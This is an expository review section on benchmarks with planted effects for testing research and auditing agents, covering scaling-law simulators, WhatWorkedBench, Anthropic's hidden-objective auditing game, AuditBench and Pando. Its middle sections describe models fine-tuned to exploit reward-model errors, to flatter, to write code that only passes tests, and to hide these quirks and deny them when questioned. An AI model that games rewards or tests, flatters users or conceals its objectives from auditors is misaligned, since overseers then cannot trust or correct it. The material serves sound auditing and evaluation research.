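Very few published environments plant effects in full-scale training. *Deep4ge* (2026) contains 14,227 training runs with faults from seven categories, but the programs come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the runs are meant to test fault detectors, not agents. The two language models in *TrainSDC* have 124 million and 135 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Using 62 runs to measure one effect is practical when a run takes minutes, but not when it takes weeks on thousands of processors. Fine-tuning a quirk into a finished model takes much less compute, because its developers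 have already done the main training.

A simulated run avoids the cost by returning a loss from a hidden formula. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, give a standard formula for the loss of a language model with *N* parameters after training on *D* tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other letters are constants that depend on the method. A designer could use this formula to plant a reversal between two optimisers. The first could have *A* = 400 and α = 0.34, and the second *A* = 191.5 and α = 0.30, with everything else equal. The second optimiser's loss is then 0.15 lower for a model with 10 million parameters but 0.03 higher for one with a billion. The two losses are equal at about 100 million parameters, so an agent that tests only smaller models will recommend the wrong optimiser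 for larger ones.

The designer knows this effect exactly and can set the noise to any level. But a simulated run has no data-loading bugs or silent faults unless someone writes them into the formula, and an agent that knows the standard formula can guess the form of the simulator's. Researchers have so far used simulated curves mainly to test statistical methods. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) generates synthetic learning curves with one standard approach and estimates the scaling law with another. This is a useful precaution because a method that assumed the same formula as the simulator would have an unfair advantage.

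### A workflow measured in full

The third construction uses real data-analysis workflows, such as image restoration, forecasting and document search, with no planted effect. For *WhatWorkedBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every configuration of these workflows before any agent saw them, and used the full table of scores as the answer key.

The catalogue has 36 tasks, built on 30 datasets or records, in eight workflow families. In 22 tasks the agent can switch four options on or off, which gives 16 configurations each, and in the other 14 it can switch six, which gives 64 each. That makes 1,248 recorded results. The workflows are small enough for one processor thread to replay all of them in about two minutes.

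The agent can read the code. It starts with two scores, one with every option off and one with every option on, and can then request more. The main limits are eight additional measurements for tasks with four options and 20 for tasks with six. At the end, the agent predicts the score of every configuration. The grader calculates each option's effect under every setting of the others from these predictions, which gives 32 effects for four options and 192 for six.

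A single average effect is not enough, because an option can help under some settings and hurt under others. In a document search example, one option makes the program record only whether a word occurs in a document, not how often. With the other settings at the example's defaults, this raises the quality score by 0.160, from 0.384 to 0.544. But if the program already dampens the influence of frequent words, the same option lowers the score by 0.084, from 0.629 to 0.544. Once the program ignores word counts, there is nothing left to dampen, so it produces the same ranking with or without dampening. In 20 of the 30 sources, some option helps in one setting and hurts in another, by more than 5% of the range of scores each time.

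A method or model that finds the best configuration is often still wrong about what the options do. With eight purchases, a statistical method that estimates the effects of single options and pairs chose the best configuration in 15 of the 22 smaller tasks. In 13 of those 15, its estimate of at least one effect was off by more than 10% of the range of scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the best configuration in seven of 18 attempts, but got every effect right to within 10% of the range in only one.

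The gap exists partly because the first test is easy. After eight purchases, the agent has seen 10 of the 16 scores. If the best configuration is equally likely to be any of the 16, someone who measured at random and picked the highest score they saw would be right 62.5% of the time, close to the statistical method's 68%. The test of effects is strict, because one bad estimate out of 32 means failure. Even so, a designer who wants to know what an agent has learned should ask for the effects. The Discovery Certification Protocol, which has the same first author as *WhatWorkedBench*, also distinguishes real discovery from a good score.

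Agents can do better than the statistical methods when they use the code. In a later round on 12 of the smaller tasks, Ning and colleagues compared DeepSeek V4 Flash's own predictions with those of a standard statistical model fitted to the same measurements. The agent scored 0.816 and the statistical model 0.669, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent's choice of measurements gave no clear advantage, since the statistical model did about as well with measurements from a fixed plan. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' evidence that agents are better at interpreting experiments than at designing them. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro also beat the statistical model on the 11 tables it delivered, but it failed to deliver the twelfth, which cancelled the gain.

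Each configuration in *WhatWorkedBench* has one fixed seed, so repeating a measurement returns the same number. This removes the need for 11 runs per arm, but the measured key may then record a chance result of that seed as an effect. For noisy training, the key should contain each configuration's average over several seeds.

### Buying recorded training runs

Meng and colleagues apply the same idea to experiments that need much more computation. They turned public records of real training runs into 30 tasks. The agent sees a catalogue of experiments, each with a charge that usually equals the computation the original run used. It requests results in batches, then submits a formula that has to predict the results of larger runs, which it cannot request. The training runs in just two of the 14 sources took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, but replaying the results takes only the agent's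 own running time.

Eight agents first solved the tasks with free access to all the catalogue results. Their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When the agents had to buy the results, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and typically spent only 4% of the cost of the full catalogue. Agents that bought everything did about as well as they had with free data, so the purchasing procedure itself did not cause the lower scores.

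A more likely reason is that the agents preferred cheap experiments. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict errors for 22 groups of image models. It bought eight results in each of four cheap groups to learn the shape of the curve, bought two small-scale results in each of 14 others, and assumed that the same exponent applied in every group. Its predictions were far worse than guessing the average, and the 14 groups with two results each produced 96% of the error. A few larger experiments in those groups could have tested the assumption.

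Results from scripted buyers, which used no language model and all fitted the same fixed formula, support the same conclusion. At 2% of the full cost, buying the cheapest experiments in every group gave a median score of −1.46, while buying across each group's price range gave about 0. Expensive runs are usually large, and an agent needs runs of different sizes to learn how performance changes with scale.

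These tasks replay real training, so their effects are as realistic as any in the field. But the designers cannot choose those effects, and an agent can only request experiments that someone has already run. It gets no credit for thinking of a better experiment outside that set.

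## Planting a behaviour in a trained model

Designers can also plant an effect after the main training, by fine-tuning the model until it shows a chosen behaviour. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease, and the planted behaviour a quirk. The investigator, a person or an AI agent, receives the model and has to work out what the designers did to it. A quirk is harder to establish precisely than a planted equation, because designers usually describe it in words and can confirm it only by testing the model.

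### A blind auditing game

The best-known example is a contest described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of other researchers to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model is a separate model that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well, including those that do so only because the reward model is wrong. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, one of which was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

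The designers first trained the model on invented documents that presented all 52 errors as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five as a test. The model also exploited held-back errors, which it had only read about. Their only link to the other 47 was that reward models supposedly scored them all highly, so the model had probably learned more than 47 separate habits. The designers could therefore put a common cause in the answer key as well as a list of symptoms. They also trained the model never to admit this cause, which it otherwise did readily.

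The four teams knew nothing about this training. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. All the teams could question the model, and three could also search a representative sample of its training data. Only those three found the right answer.

The successful teams did it by finding the small set of documents about reward models, which let them read the list of errors or ask the model for it. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into features that people can label. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. Marks and colleagues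 later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

The autoencoder was more useful when the researchers started from a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text returned only recipes, but the autoencoder's active features included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

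With four teams and one model, the game provides little evidence about which tools are best. Access to the data also made the task easier than a real audit would be, because the documents used to plant the objective also explained it. Anthropic acknowledges that a real fault may not come from such a set of documents.

### The open replication

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not study the original model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the planting in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used the same invented documents but a simpler method to teach the model to exploit the errors. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and counted how many errors each one exploited. They paired the two answers that exploited the most errors with the two that exploited the fewest, then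 applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other.

DPO also made the model exploit the held-back errors more often. When the researchers trained it to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited those errors less often than before. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which an answer could have exploited a held-back error but did not. Imitation would teach the model not to exploit those errors either, whereas DPO trains only on the difference between two answers, and usually neither exploited the error. If so, a small flaw in the data determined whether the model learned a general objective or only specific habits.

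The objective is harder to extract from the replication than from the original. When the researchers had each model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of samples from the original revealed information about reward-model errors, compared with almost none from the replication. Asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4% of samples from the original but failed on the replication.

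The evidence that the replication has a general objective is weaker, though. In a further test, the model read news articles, one of which revealed a new preference. During training, the gap between how often Claude followed the preference when it belonged to a reward model and when it belonged to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, grew by 11 percentage points. Llama showed only a small difference, within the margin of error. An answer key for Llama could safely list the errors it exploits, but it is less certain that Llama seeks a high reward-model score. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so the replication doesn't show whether people could find the objective.

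### How AuditBench plants its quirks

Testing a tool on a single model organism cannot show whether it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each acts as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 quirks. Some quirks, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

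The team planted every quirk in two ways. The first, transcript distillation, fine-tunes Llama on conversations that show the quirk. For each quirk, the team instructed a Claude model to play PRISM-4 and collected 3,000 conversations in scenarios meant to bring the quirk out. Some were borderline cases in which the quirk should not appear, so that Llama would learn when not to show it. Another 3,000 conversations began with ordinary requests, to keep Llama's behaviour normal elsewhere. Llama learned only from the assistant's side of these conversations.

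Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour instead of examples. For each quirk, the team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the quirk in PRISM-4. Llama then shows the quirk when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4, although it was never trained on a conversation in which PRISM-4 does so. Using both methods makes the benchmark less dependent on the traces that either kind of fine-tuning leaves in a model.

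After this stage, many models stated their quirk when asked, especially those trained on documents. An agent could have scored well just by asking, which is poor practice for finding a fault that a model conceals. The team therefore trained the models not to confess. An automated interrogator questioned a Claude model instructed to act out the quirk and deny it. The interrogator could sometimes write the opening words of the reply (prefilling). Whenever the Claude model confessed, another model rewrote the reply to remove the confession.

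Half of the models learned by imitating the rewritten replies. The other half learned by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confessed less often. Both methods included 1,000 conversations that showed the quirk, so the models would not lose it while learning to hide it. Combining fourteen quirks with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

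The first version contained an unintended effect. When the team scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations, it found 2,240 in which a model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. All but five came from KTO models. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for KTO had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated its experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The grader would have marked an agent wrong for reporting the invented messages, which is a good reason to read a sample of investigations before trusting the scores.

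### How often the agent succeeds

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could write about 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them matched the planted quirk. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 plain-text openings, the model under investigation continues each one outside the chat format, and the agent receives all the results.

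Most of this gain came from the models trained on documents. The agent with the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those that had learned by imitation to hide their quirk, and in 82.6% of runs on the KTO versions. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. On the KTO versions of these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

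This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text. The tool can then recover parts of the description that planted the quirk, much as the winning teams in 2025 found the documents about reward models. The 86.6% success rate therefore partly measures how well the agent can retrieve a written answer. A model that developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training may contain no such description, so the lower scores on models trained on conversations probably better indicate how well the agent would do on it.

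Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 quirks. This effect of the training method is large enough to matter to anyone comparing tools. A stronger investigator would probably do better on all of these models.

### From evidence to an answer

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

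One version of the tool let the agent have the model continue plain text, but the agent had to write the openings itself. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never used it. With this version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained models whose quirks the helper model's version reliably exposed.

Other tools misled the agent. One shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, which often made the models report faults they did not have. The agent investigated those faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for ordinary chat. Another tool supplied 50 summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program. After reading them, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and it succeeded in 30.9% of runs.

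The agent did not always form the right hypothesis, even when it had relevant evidence. One model writes code that only returns the expected test results and presents it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

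Recognising evidence for a known quirk is easier than thinking of the quirk. A test that only checks whether a tool's output contains evidence will therefore overstate how much the tool helps. Designers can learn why an investigation failed by checking it for evidence of the quirk. If the evidence is there, the agent missed it; if not, either the tool didn't surface it or the agent didn't use the tool well.

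### Checking that the quirk is there

Before any agent investigates, the designer has to show that the quirk appears when it should and only then. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measure this with two rates. The trigger rate is the share of triggering inputs on which the model shows the behaviour, and the counterfactual rate is the share of matched inputs without the trigger on which it does.

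One of their planted biases makes a medical model choose aggressive treatment for young patients. Suppose a designer trains two candidate models and tests each on 50 cases with a young patient and 50 matched cases with an older one. The candidates' results below are invented, but the original model's are close to the rates that Wang, Bau and Wallace measured.

| Model | Aggressive treatment, young patient | Aggressive treatment, older patient |
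|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 of 50 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Candidate A | 36 of 50 (72%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Candidate B | 41 of 50 (82%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

Candidate B has the higher trigger rate, but it recommends aggressive treatment to almost everyone, so the answer key "treats young patients aggressively" would miss what it does. Compared with the original model, Candidate A's rate of aggressive recommendations rose by 42 percentage points for young patients and only four for older ones, so the same key would describe it well. The comparison is needed because aggressive treatment is sometimes the correct choice.

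For this bias, Wang and colleagues required a trigger rate of at least 60% and a counterfactual rate of at most 30%. Only 43 of 279 candidates passed. Across the three biases they planted, 163 of 603 candidates (27%) passed, so a designer who skips this check could easily release a model without the intended quirk.

Fifty cases are also few for this purpose. A candidate with a true trigger rate of 55% would still reach 30 out of 50 more than a quarter of the time. A designer who trains hundreds of candidates and keeps those that pass will therefore keep some that should have failed. The designer should test the kept candidates again on new cases.

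A low counterfactual rate can also mean that the model is broken. In one variant of the training to plant a bias against Asian patients, the average counterfactual rate was 11%, below the original model's 24%. But the trigger rate was only 17%, and 70.3% of the responses contained no readable answer. Reporting the share of unusable responses next to the two rates helps identify such cases.

The choice of training data can make a model more likely to learn when to show a planted behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. Wang and colleagues used 1,500 triggering cases per bias and added 500 without the trigger, in which the model had to give the normal answer. They made the biased answer medically correct in half of the triggering cases to limit the loss of medical accuracy, and wrong in the other half so that the model couldn't do well while ignoring the patient's age.

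The published check for AuditBench covers only the trigger rate. AuditBench tested each model on 50 scenarios meant to bring out its quirk, and every model showed the quirk more strongly than Llama without the quirk training. A counterfactual test of the model that praises Anthropic's researchers could send it the same draft twice, once from an Anthropic researcher and once from someone at another company.

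### Hidden decision rules

A quirk such as flattery has no sharp boundary, so its designers cannot say exactly which replies show it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a rule that settles every case. Each model answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. The rule is a decision tree that checks between one and four of those facts. A tree with two checks might return yes for red cars with more than 200 horsepower and blue cars with less than 150, and no for all others.

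The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples per rule. They phrased the examples in about 1,000 ways so that the model would learn the rule and not the wording. They kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

Pando also controls what the investigator can learn by asking the model. A tool that reads a model's activations may look useful even when a question would have revealed as much. A third of the models therefore learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a false reason that mentions only facts the rule ignores. There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, three kinds of explanation and four tree sizes.

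The agent sees a model's decisions on ten random cases out of 100 and states a rule, which a second language model applies to the other 90. When the models gave true reasons, adding those reasons to the ten decisions raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. False reasons lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%. When the models gave no reasons, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributes to a decision. It raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools that inspect a model's internals did not reliably raise it.

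The larger trees are a poor test of any tool. Without a tool, accuracy fell from 94.4% with one check to 57.2% with four. A tree with four checks has 16 possible paths, and ten random cases cover only seven or eight of them on average. Always giving the more common answer would be right 50% to 60% of the time. Asking which facts the rule uses is more informative. On these trees, relevance patching raised the score for identifying the right facts from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100, but it raised accuracy by less than four percentage points.

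Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on such simple rules is unlikely to succeed on real problems. This is reasonable for tools that should work on any model, but less convincing for sparse autoencoders. Those used in Pando were trained on Gemma before it was fine-tuned, so they may have had no feature for an artificial rule about cars. In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder raised success from one run in 16 to eight in 16 on a model trained to express scepticism about AI regulation, a topic that is common in ordinary text. Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools, as Wang and colleagues found when they retrained 80 of the Pando models.

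The planted tree is exact, but the model can depart from it in up to 5% of cases, so Zhong and colleagues score the agent against both. They compare the agent's predictions with the model's actual decisions, and the facts it names with the tree.

### Networks with a known circuit

Designers can avoid even this small mismatch by calculating a network's weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

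For example, a program might read a string of letters and report, at each position, what share of the letters so far were *x*. It first marks each letter 1 if it is an *x* and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. In the transformer, the compiler implements the first step in a component that processes each position separately, and the second in an attention head, which combines information from several positions. The answer key therefore contains both the rule and the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that carry out the calculation and how they connect.

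*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) used the Tracr compiler to generate a large set of programs with their weights, and trained a model to recover the program from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, but more than 70% of its answers did the same thing as the original program. A grader that required an exact match would therefore have rejected more than half of the correct answers.

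This success may not carry over to ordinary networks. The compiler arranges weights in a simple, regular pattern, which a model can learn by training on thousands of compiled networks. Nothing in ordinary training pushes weights towards such a regular pattern.

A compromise is to train a network to contain a chosen circuit. The designer writes a program and decides which part of the network should hold each of its intermediate results. During training, the designer runs the network on two inputs and copies one intermediate result from the first run into the second. Making the same swap in the program gives the target output, and training penalises any difference from it. The trained weights look less artificial than compiled ones, but the designer has to test how closely the network follows the program.

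### An exact key or a realistic model

The more a plant resembles an ordinary language model, the less its designers usually know about it.

| Plant | What the designers know | What remains uncertain | Closeness to ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Every step and its place in the network | Nothing about the calculation | A short program with no training |
| Pando's decision trees | The facts, limits and outcomes of the rule | Up to 5% of decisions, and how the network makes them | A small language model with one artificial task |
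| Medical biases | The trigger and the favoured answer | How strongly the bias affects other medical questions | A chat model with a plausible fault |
| AuditBench's quirks | A short description of the behaviour | The limits of the quirk, and any side effects | A large chat model in open conversation |
| Reward-model objective | The 52 invented errors | How far one objective explains the behaviour | A commercial model with several stages of training |

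*Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model, so planting an exact circuit will probably remain limited to small networks. Precision and realism conflict less when the thing planted is a behaviour. The medical biases were planted in an ordinary chat model, yet a program can insert or remove their trigger and check the answer. The designers of a quirk like flattery could gain some of this precision by listing, before training, cases that should count and cases that should not.

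The best choice depends on what the task is meant to measure. Testing a claim that a tool locates the part of a network responsible for a decision requires a plant with a known circuit, because in AuditBench nobody knows which part that is. An AuditBench model is a better test of an agent that has to decide what to ask, because the agent gets no list of ten facts and has to think of the hypothesis itself.

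## Making sure the effect can be found but not guessed or looked up

A planted task measures discovery only if an agent can succeed by investigating and cannot succeed any other way. Designers have to check both conditions before they run any agents. Otherwise, a low score could result from an effect that nobody could find rather than from weak reasoning, and a high score could come from a guess or a stray file that reveals the effect rather than from skill.

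### Effects that no experiment can settle

An effect is identifiable if the permitted experiments can, in principle, tell it apart from every rival explanation. To state this exactly, let θ stand for the unknown quantities in the hidden system, and let *f*(θ, *e*) be the result of experiment *e* without noise. The quantities are identifiable if, for any two different candidates θ₁ and θ₂, at least one permitted experiment *e* gives different results:

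*f*(θ₁, *e*) ≠ *f*(θ₂, *e*)

More data cannot make up for a failure of this condition, because the two candidates agree on every reading the agent could ever take.

Suppose two particles attract each other with a force

*F* = β*q*₁*q*₂/*r*²

where *r* is their distance, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their charges and β is the strength of the force. The agent can choose *r* and measure *F*. The designer sets β to 6 and both charges to 1, and the answer key asks for β. But a β of 1 with charges of 2 and 3 gives the same force at every distance. An agent that measures a thousand distances learns that the product of the three numbers is 6, and nothing more. Swapping in other particles would reveal the ratios between charges, but doubling every charge and dividing β by four would still leave every force as it was. The agent needs at least one particle whose charge it already knows.

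In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) built a two-body test world with this kind of ambiguity and a program that detects it. The program changes each unknown quantity slightly and calculates the effect on every reading. In the example above, raising β by 1% raises every force by 1%, and so does raising *q*₁ by 1%, so no reading can separate the two. The program stores these effects in a matrix with one column per unknown. If the rank of the matrix is lower than the number of columns, the data leave at least one combination of the unknowns undetermined.

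The program then checks whether other permitted experiments would help. This check matters when an agent stops improving, because the remedy depends on the reason. The agent may have enough data but not have found the law. It may also need a better experiment of the same kind, or one that the rules do not allow. In a drug model that Shetty and Braga-Neto tested, no schedule of oral doses could determine all the unknowns, and the program recommended adding an intravenous dose, as pharmacologists already do.

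They also ran the program on ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of differential equations, under the rules that another discovery agent had used. Of the 62 systems with unknown constants, the first data were enough to determine all the constants in 60. A model of harvesting needed data from one more starting condition. For the last system, an electrical circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, no permitted experiment could determine all the constants.

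The failure they found in DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of altered physical laws, was more serious. In two of its 11 public worlds, the top grade for the explanation depends on a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 submissions that predicted the motion accurately in these worlds failed on the explanation, compared with five of nine such submissions in identifiable worlds. A gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The two groups of worlds may also differ in difficulty, so the calculation showing that permitted experiments cannot make the distinction is stronger evidence. Testing predictions could not have exposed the fault, because the predictions only concern permitted kinds of experiment, for which the rival explanations predict the same results.

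An agent could still pass such a world by guessing correctly, but an honest investigator would fail it. Wiemann and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the 22 worlds in at least one of five attempts. If none of those passes came from the two faulty worlds, it passed 11 of the 20 solvable ones. This correction is small, but it is larger when only the public half is used.

A designer who finds such a fault can allow another experiment, drop the problem, or change the key so that it asks for the product instead of β. Lorup filters out problems that require impossible distinctions, and cites the DiscoverPhysics case as the reason. The check works only near one set of values, so it can miss a second solution far away. It also compares different values within one model, not different kinds of model. A quantity can also be identifiable in principle but affect the readings so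 weakly that noise hides it. It is therefore still worth showing that some solver can find the answer within the permitted budget.

### Keeping out shortcuts

Lorup applies this test and a test for shortcuts to every difficulty level of *Openhagen Worlds* before any agent plays it. The combined procedure, which the November 2026 preprint calls a calibration gate, runs three kinds of scripted policy on the same 64 problems.

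| Policy | What it does | Condition for admitting the level |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Tracks the hypotheses that fit the evidence, runs the experiment that best divides them, and answers when one is left | Solves at least 75% (48 of 64) |
| Naive policy | Follows the best plausible strategy that involves no deduction, such as testing things in a fixed order | Solves at most 25% (16 of 64) |
| Shortcuts | Follow a specific habit, such as measuring only at the two safety limits or submitting another problem's answer | Each solves at most 35% (22 of 64) |

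In one of the causal problems, the agent has to find which of humidity, pressure and turbidity are direct causes of a variable called growth. An unobserved cause affects both growth and humidity, so an analyst who only runs a regression would wrongly include humidity. The oracle raises humidity by 4.9 units, and growth rises by 6.7 and pressure by 5.5. It then raises pressure by 5.8, and growth rises by 7.5, or about 1.3 per unit. The 5.5-unit rise in pressure would therefore increase growth by about 7.1, slightly more than the 6.7 observed. The rules state that any direct effect is at least 0.6 per unit, so a direct effect of humidity would have added or removed at least 2.9 units, and humidity must therefore act only through pressure. Setting turbidity barely changes growth, so the oracle correctly answers "pressure".

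The limits for the other policies are above zero because weak strategies sometimes succeed by luck. On the easiest level of another family, one of 32 samples is contaminated and the agent can test five groups of samples. Testing half of the remaining samples each time always finds the contaminated one, because 2⁵ is 32. Testing five samples one by one and then guessing among the rest finds it with a probability of 5/32 + 1/32, or 19%. Lorup's naive policy scored 19% on this level.

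Sixty-four problems are few for enforcing a limit of 25%. Suppose a naive policy has a true success rate of 30%, so that the level ought to fail. The policy still stays within the limit if it solves 16 problems or fewer, and the probability of that is

Σ C(64, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(64−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 16, ≈ 0.23

A level that is too easy to exploit therefore passes almost one time in four. The test also wrongly rejects about one in eight levels on which the naive policy's true rate is an acceptable 20%.

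Lorup reduces the problem by testing many of the levels on a second set of 64 problems. A policy with a true success rate of 30% would pass both tests only about 5% of the time. A single test on 400 problems would lower that chance to below 2%, and scripted policies take little compute to run. The published levels also have some margin, since no naive policy scored above 19% in the original tests. In a later audit with fresh problems, one naive policy solved 17 of 64, one more than allowed, on a level that had already passed twice. Random variation can easily explain one such result among the 35 levels in that part of the audit.

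A larger weakness, which Lorup acknowledges, is that the gate covers only the shortcuts someone thought to write down. The preprint gives two examples. In some multi-stage control problems, an agent has to tune one control loop that works through another. A script that assumed the inner loop was perfect solved between 44% and 72% of these problems. Lorup reports this shortcut but does not apply the limit to it, so the levels stayed in. In the second example, a small model trained on the causal problems answered 19 of 24 questions about joint effects without running any intervention, compared with 5 of 23 before training. Its shortcut gives an acceptable answer on at most 16% of problems, well within the gate's limits, but that was enough for the model to keep using it.

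To guard against answers that were guessed or looked up, a grader can check the agent's experiments as well as its answer. Every run in *Openhagen Worlds* records what the agent measured, so a grader can refuse credit for a causal answer if the agent never intervened. However, someone has to decide which experiments a valid investigation must include, and an agent that uses a good but unexpected method may lose credit.

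### Agents compared with the oracle

The oracle's score is also a fair upper reference for agents' scores. If the oracle solves 80% of the problems on a level, an agent that solves 70% is close to the most that can be solved from the evidence. The table below covers 84 of Lorup's harder problems, including the chains in which each answer depends on earlier ones.

| Solver | Single questions (42) | Chains of three or five stages (28) | Chains of eight or more stages (14) |
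|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default | 19 | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort | 29 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 | 8 |
| Oracle | 38 | 28 | 13 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, nearly matches the oracle on everything but the longest chains. The chains are hard mainly because old readings disappear from view, and the agent has to decide what to write in a small notebook. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its default setting solved 96% of the five-stage group-testing problems but only 6% of the eight-stage ones. In several families of even longer trial versions, GPT-6.1 Sol solved none of the eight problems, while the oracle solved all eight. In almost all of its failed runs on the first set of long chains, GPT-6.1 Sol left space in the notebook unused.

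These comparisons are limited because each cell covers one problem per family and level, GPT-6.1 Sol had no token limit and used a different interface, and Lorup adjusted the difficulty of the harder levels to suit DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Still, the gap on the longest chains is clear for every model, and missing evidence cannot explain it because the oracle solved 13 of the 14.

Lorup also uses the oracle to find out which skill a task tests. A script runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order, whatever the results, and the oracle then analyzes the readings. In one family, where the agent must distinguish between four chemical mechanisms, this solves 98% to 100% of the basic problems, so choosing experiments hardly matters there and the difficulty lies in the analysis. In the family with hidden rules about triples of numbers, the same procedure solves only 2% to 28%, so the agent has to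 choose its tests well.

Qwen3.8-27B solved 65% of the mechanism problems but only 3% of the rule problems, although the oracle solved more than 90% of both. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that agents interpret experiments better than they design them, but the two families also differ in other ways, and the harder levels offer some evidence against that finding. On those levels, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B ran similar numbers of experiments, but Flash succeeded almost four times as often, and Lorup attributes most of the difference to what each model inferred from the readings. A low score in the fixed-order test can also have more than one cause. In a family about signalling networks, the test solves at most 17% of the problems, but a plan worked out in advance from the network's map solves them without reacting to any result.

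### Agents without experiments

A scripted shortcut can use only what its designer wrote into it, but a language model can also use information from its training data. The Discovery Certification Protocol, described in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026), therefore tests whether other agents can get the same result without doing the experiments.

An agent does its research normally and submits a result, which the auditors score on data the agent has not seen. Fresh agents with the same model, tools and budget then try to reach that score. They receive everything the original agent had at the start and every web page it read, but not its notes or measurements. They can reason and write code, but their requests for measurements return nothing useful. Any valid method counts. If one of them reaches the original score, within a small tolerance, the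 auditors reject the claim that the result depended on the experiments.

If none of them does, the auditors can calculate how often such a recovery might still happen. Let *p* be the probability that one fresh attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to a chosen error rate α:

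(1 − *p*)^*n* = α, so *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

Ning and colleagues chose α = 0.01 and ran 96 attempts, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468

So with 99% confidence, a fresh attempt would succeed at most 4.7% of the time. The confidence is one-sided because only an upper limit matters here. At the more common 95% level, the same result would give a bound of 3.1%, so bounds from different studies are comparable only if their confidence levels match. The attempts can also miss a rare route to the answer. If one attempt in 100 would succeed, 96 attempts would all fail 38% of the time.

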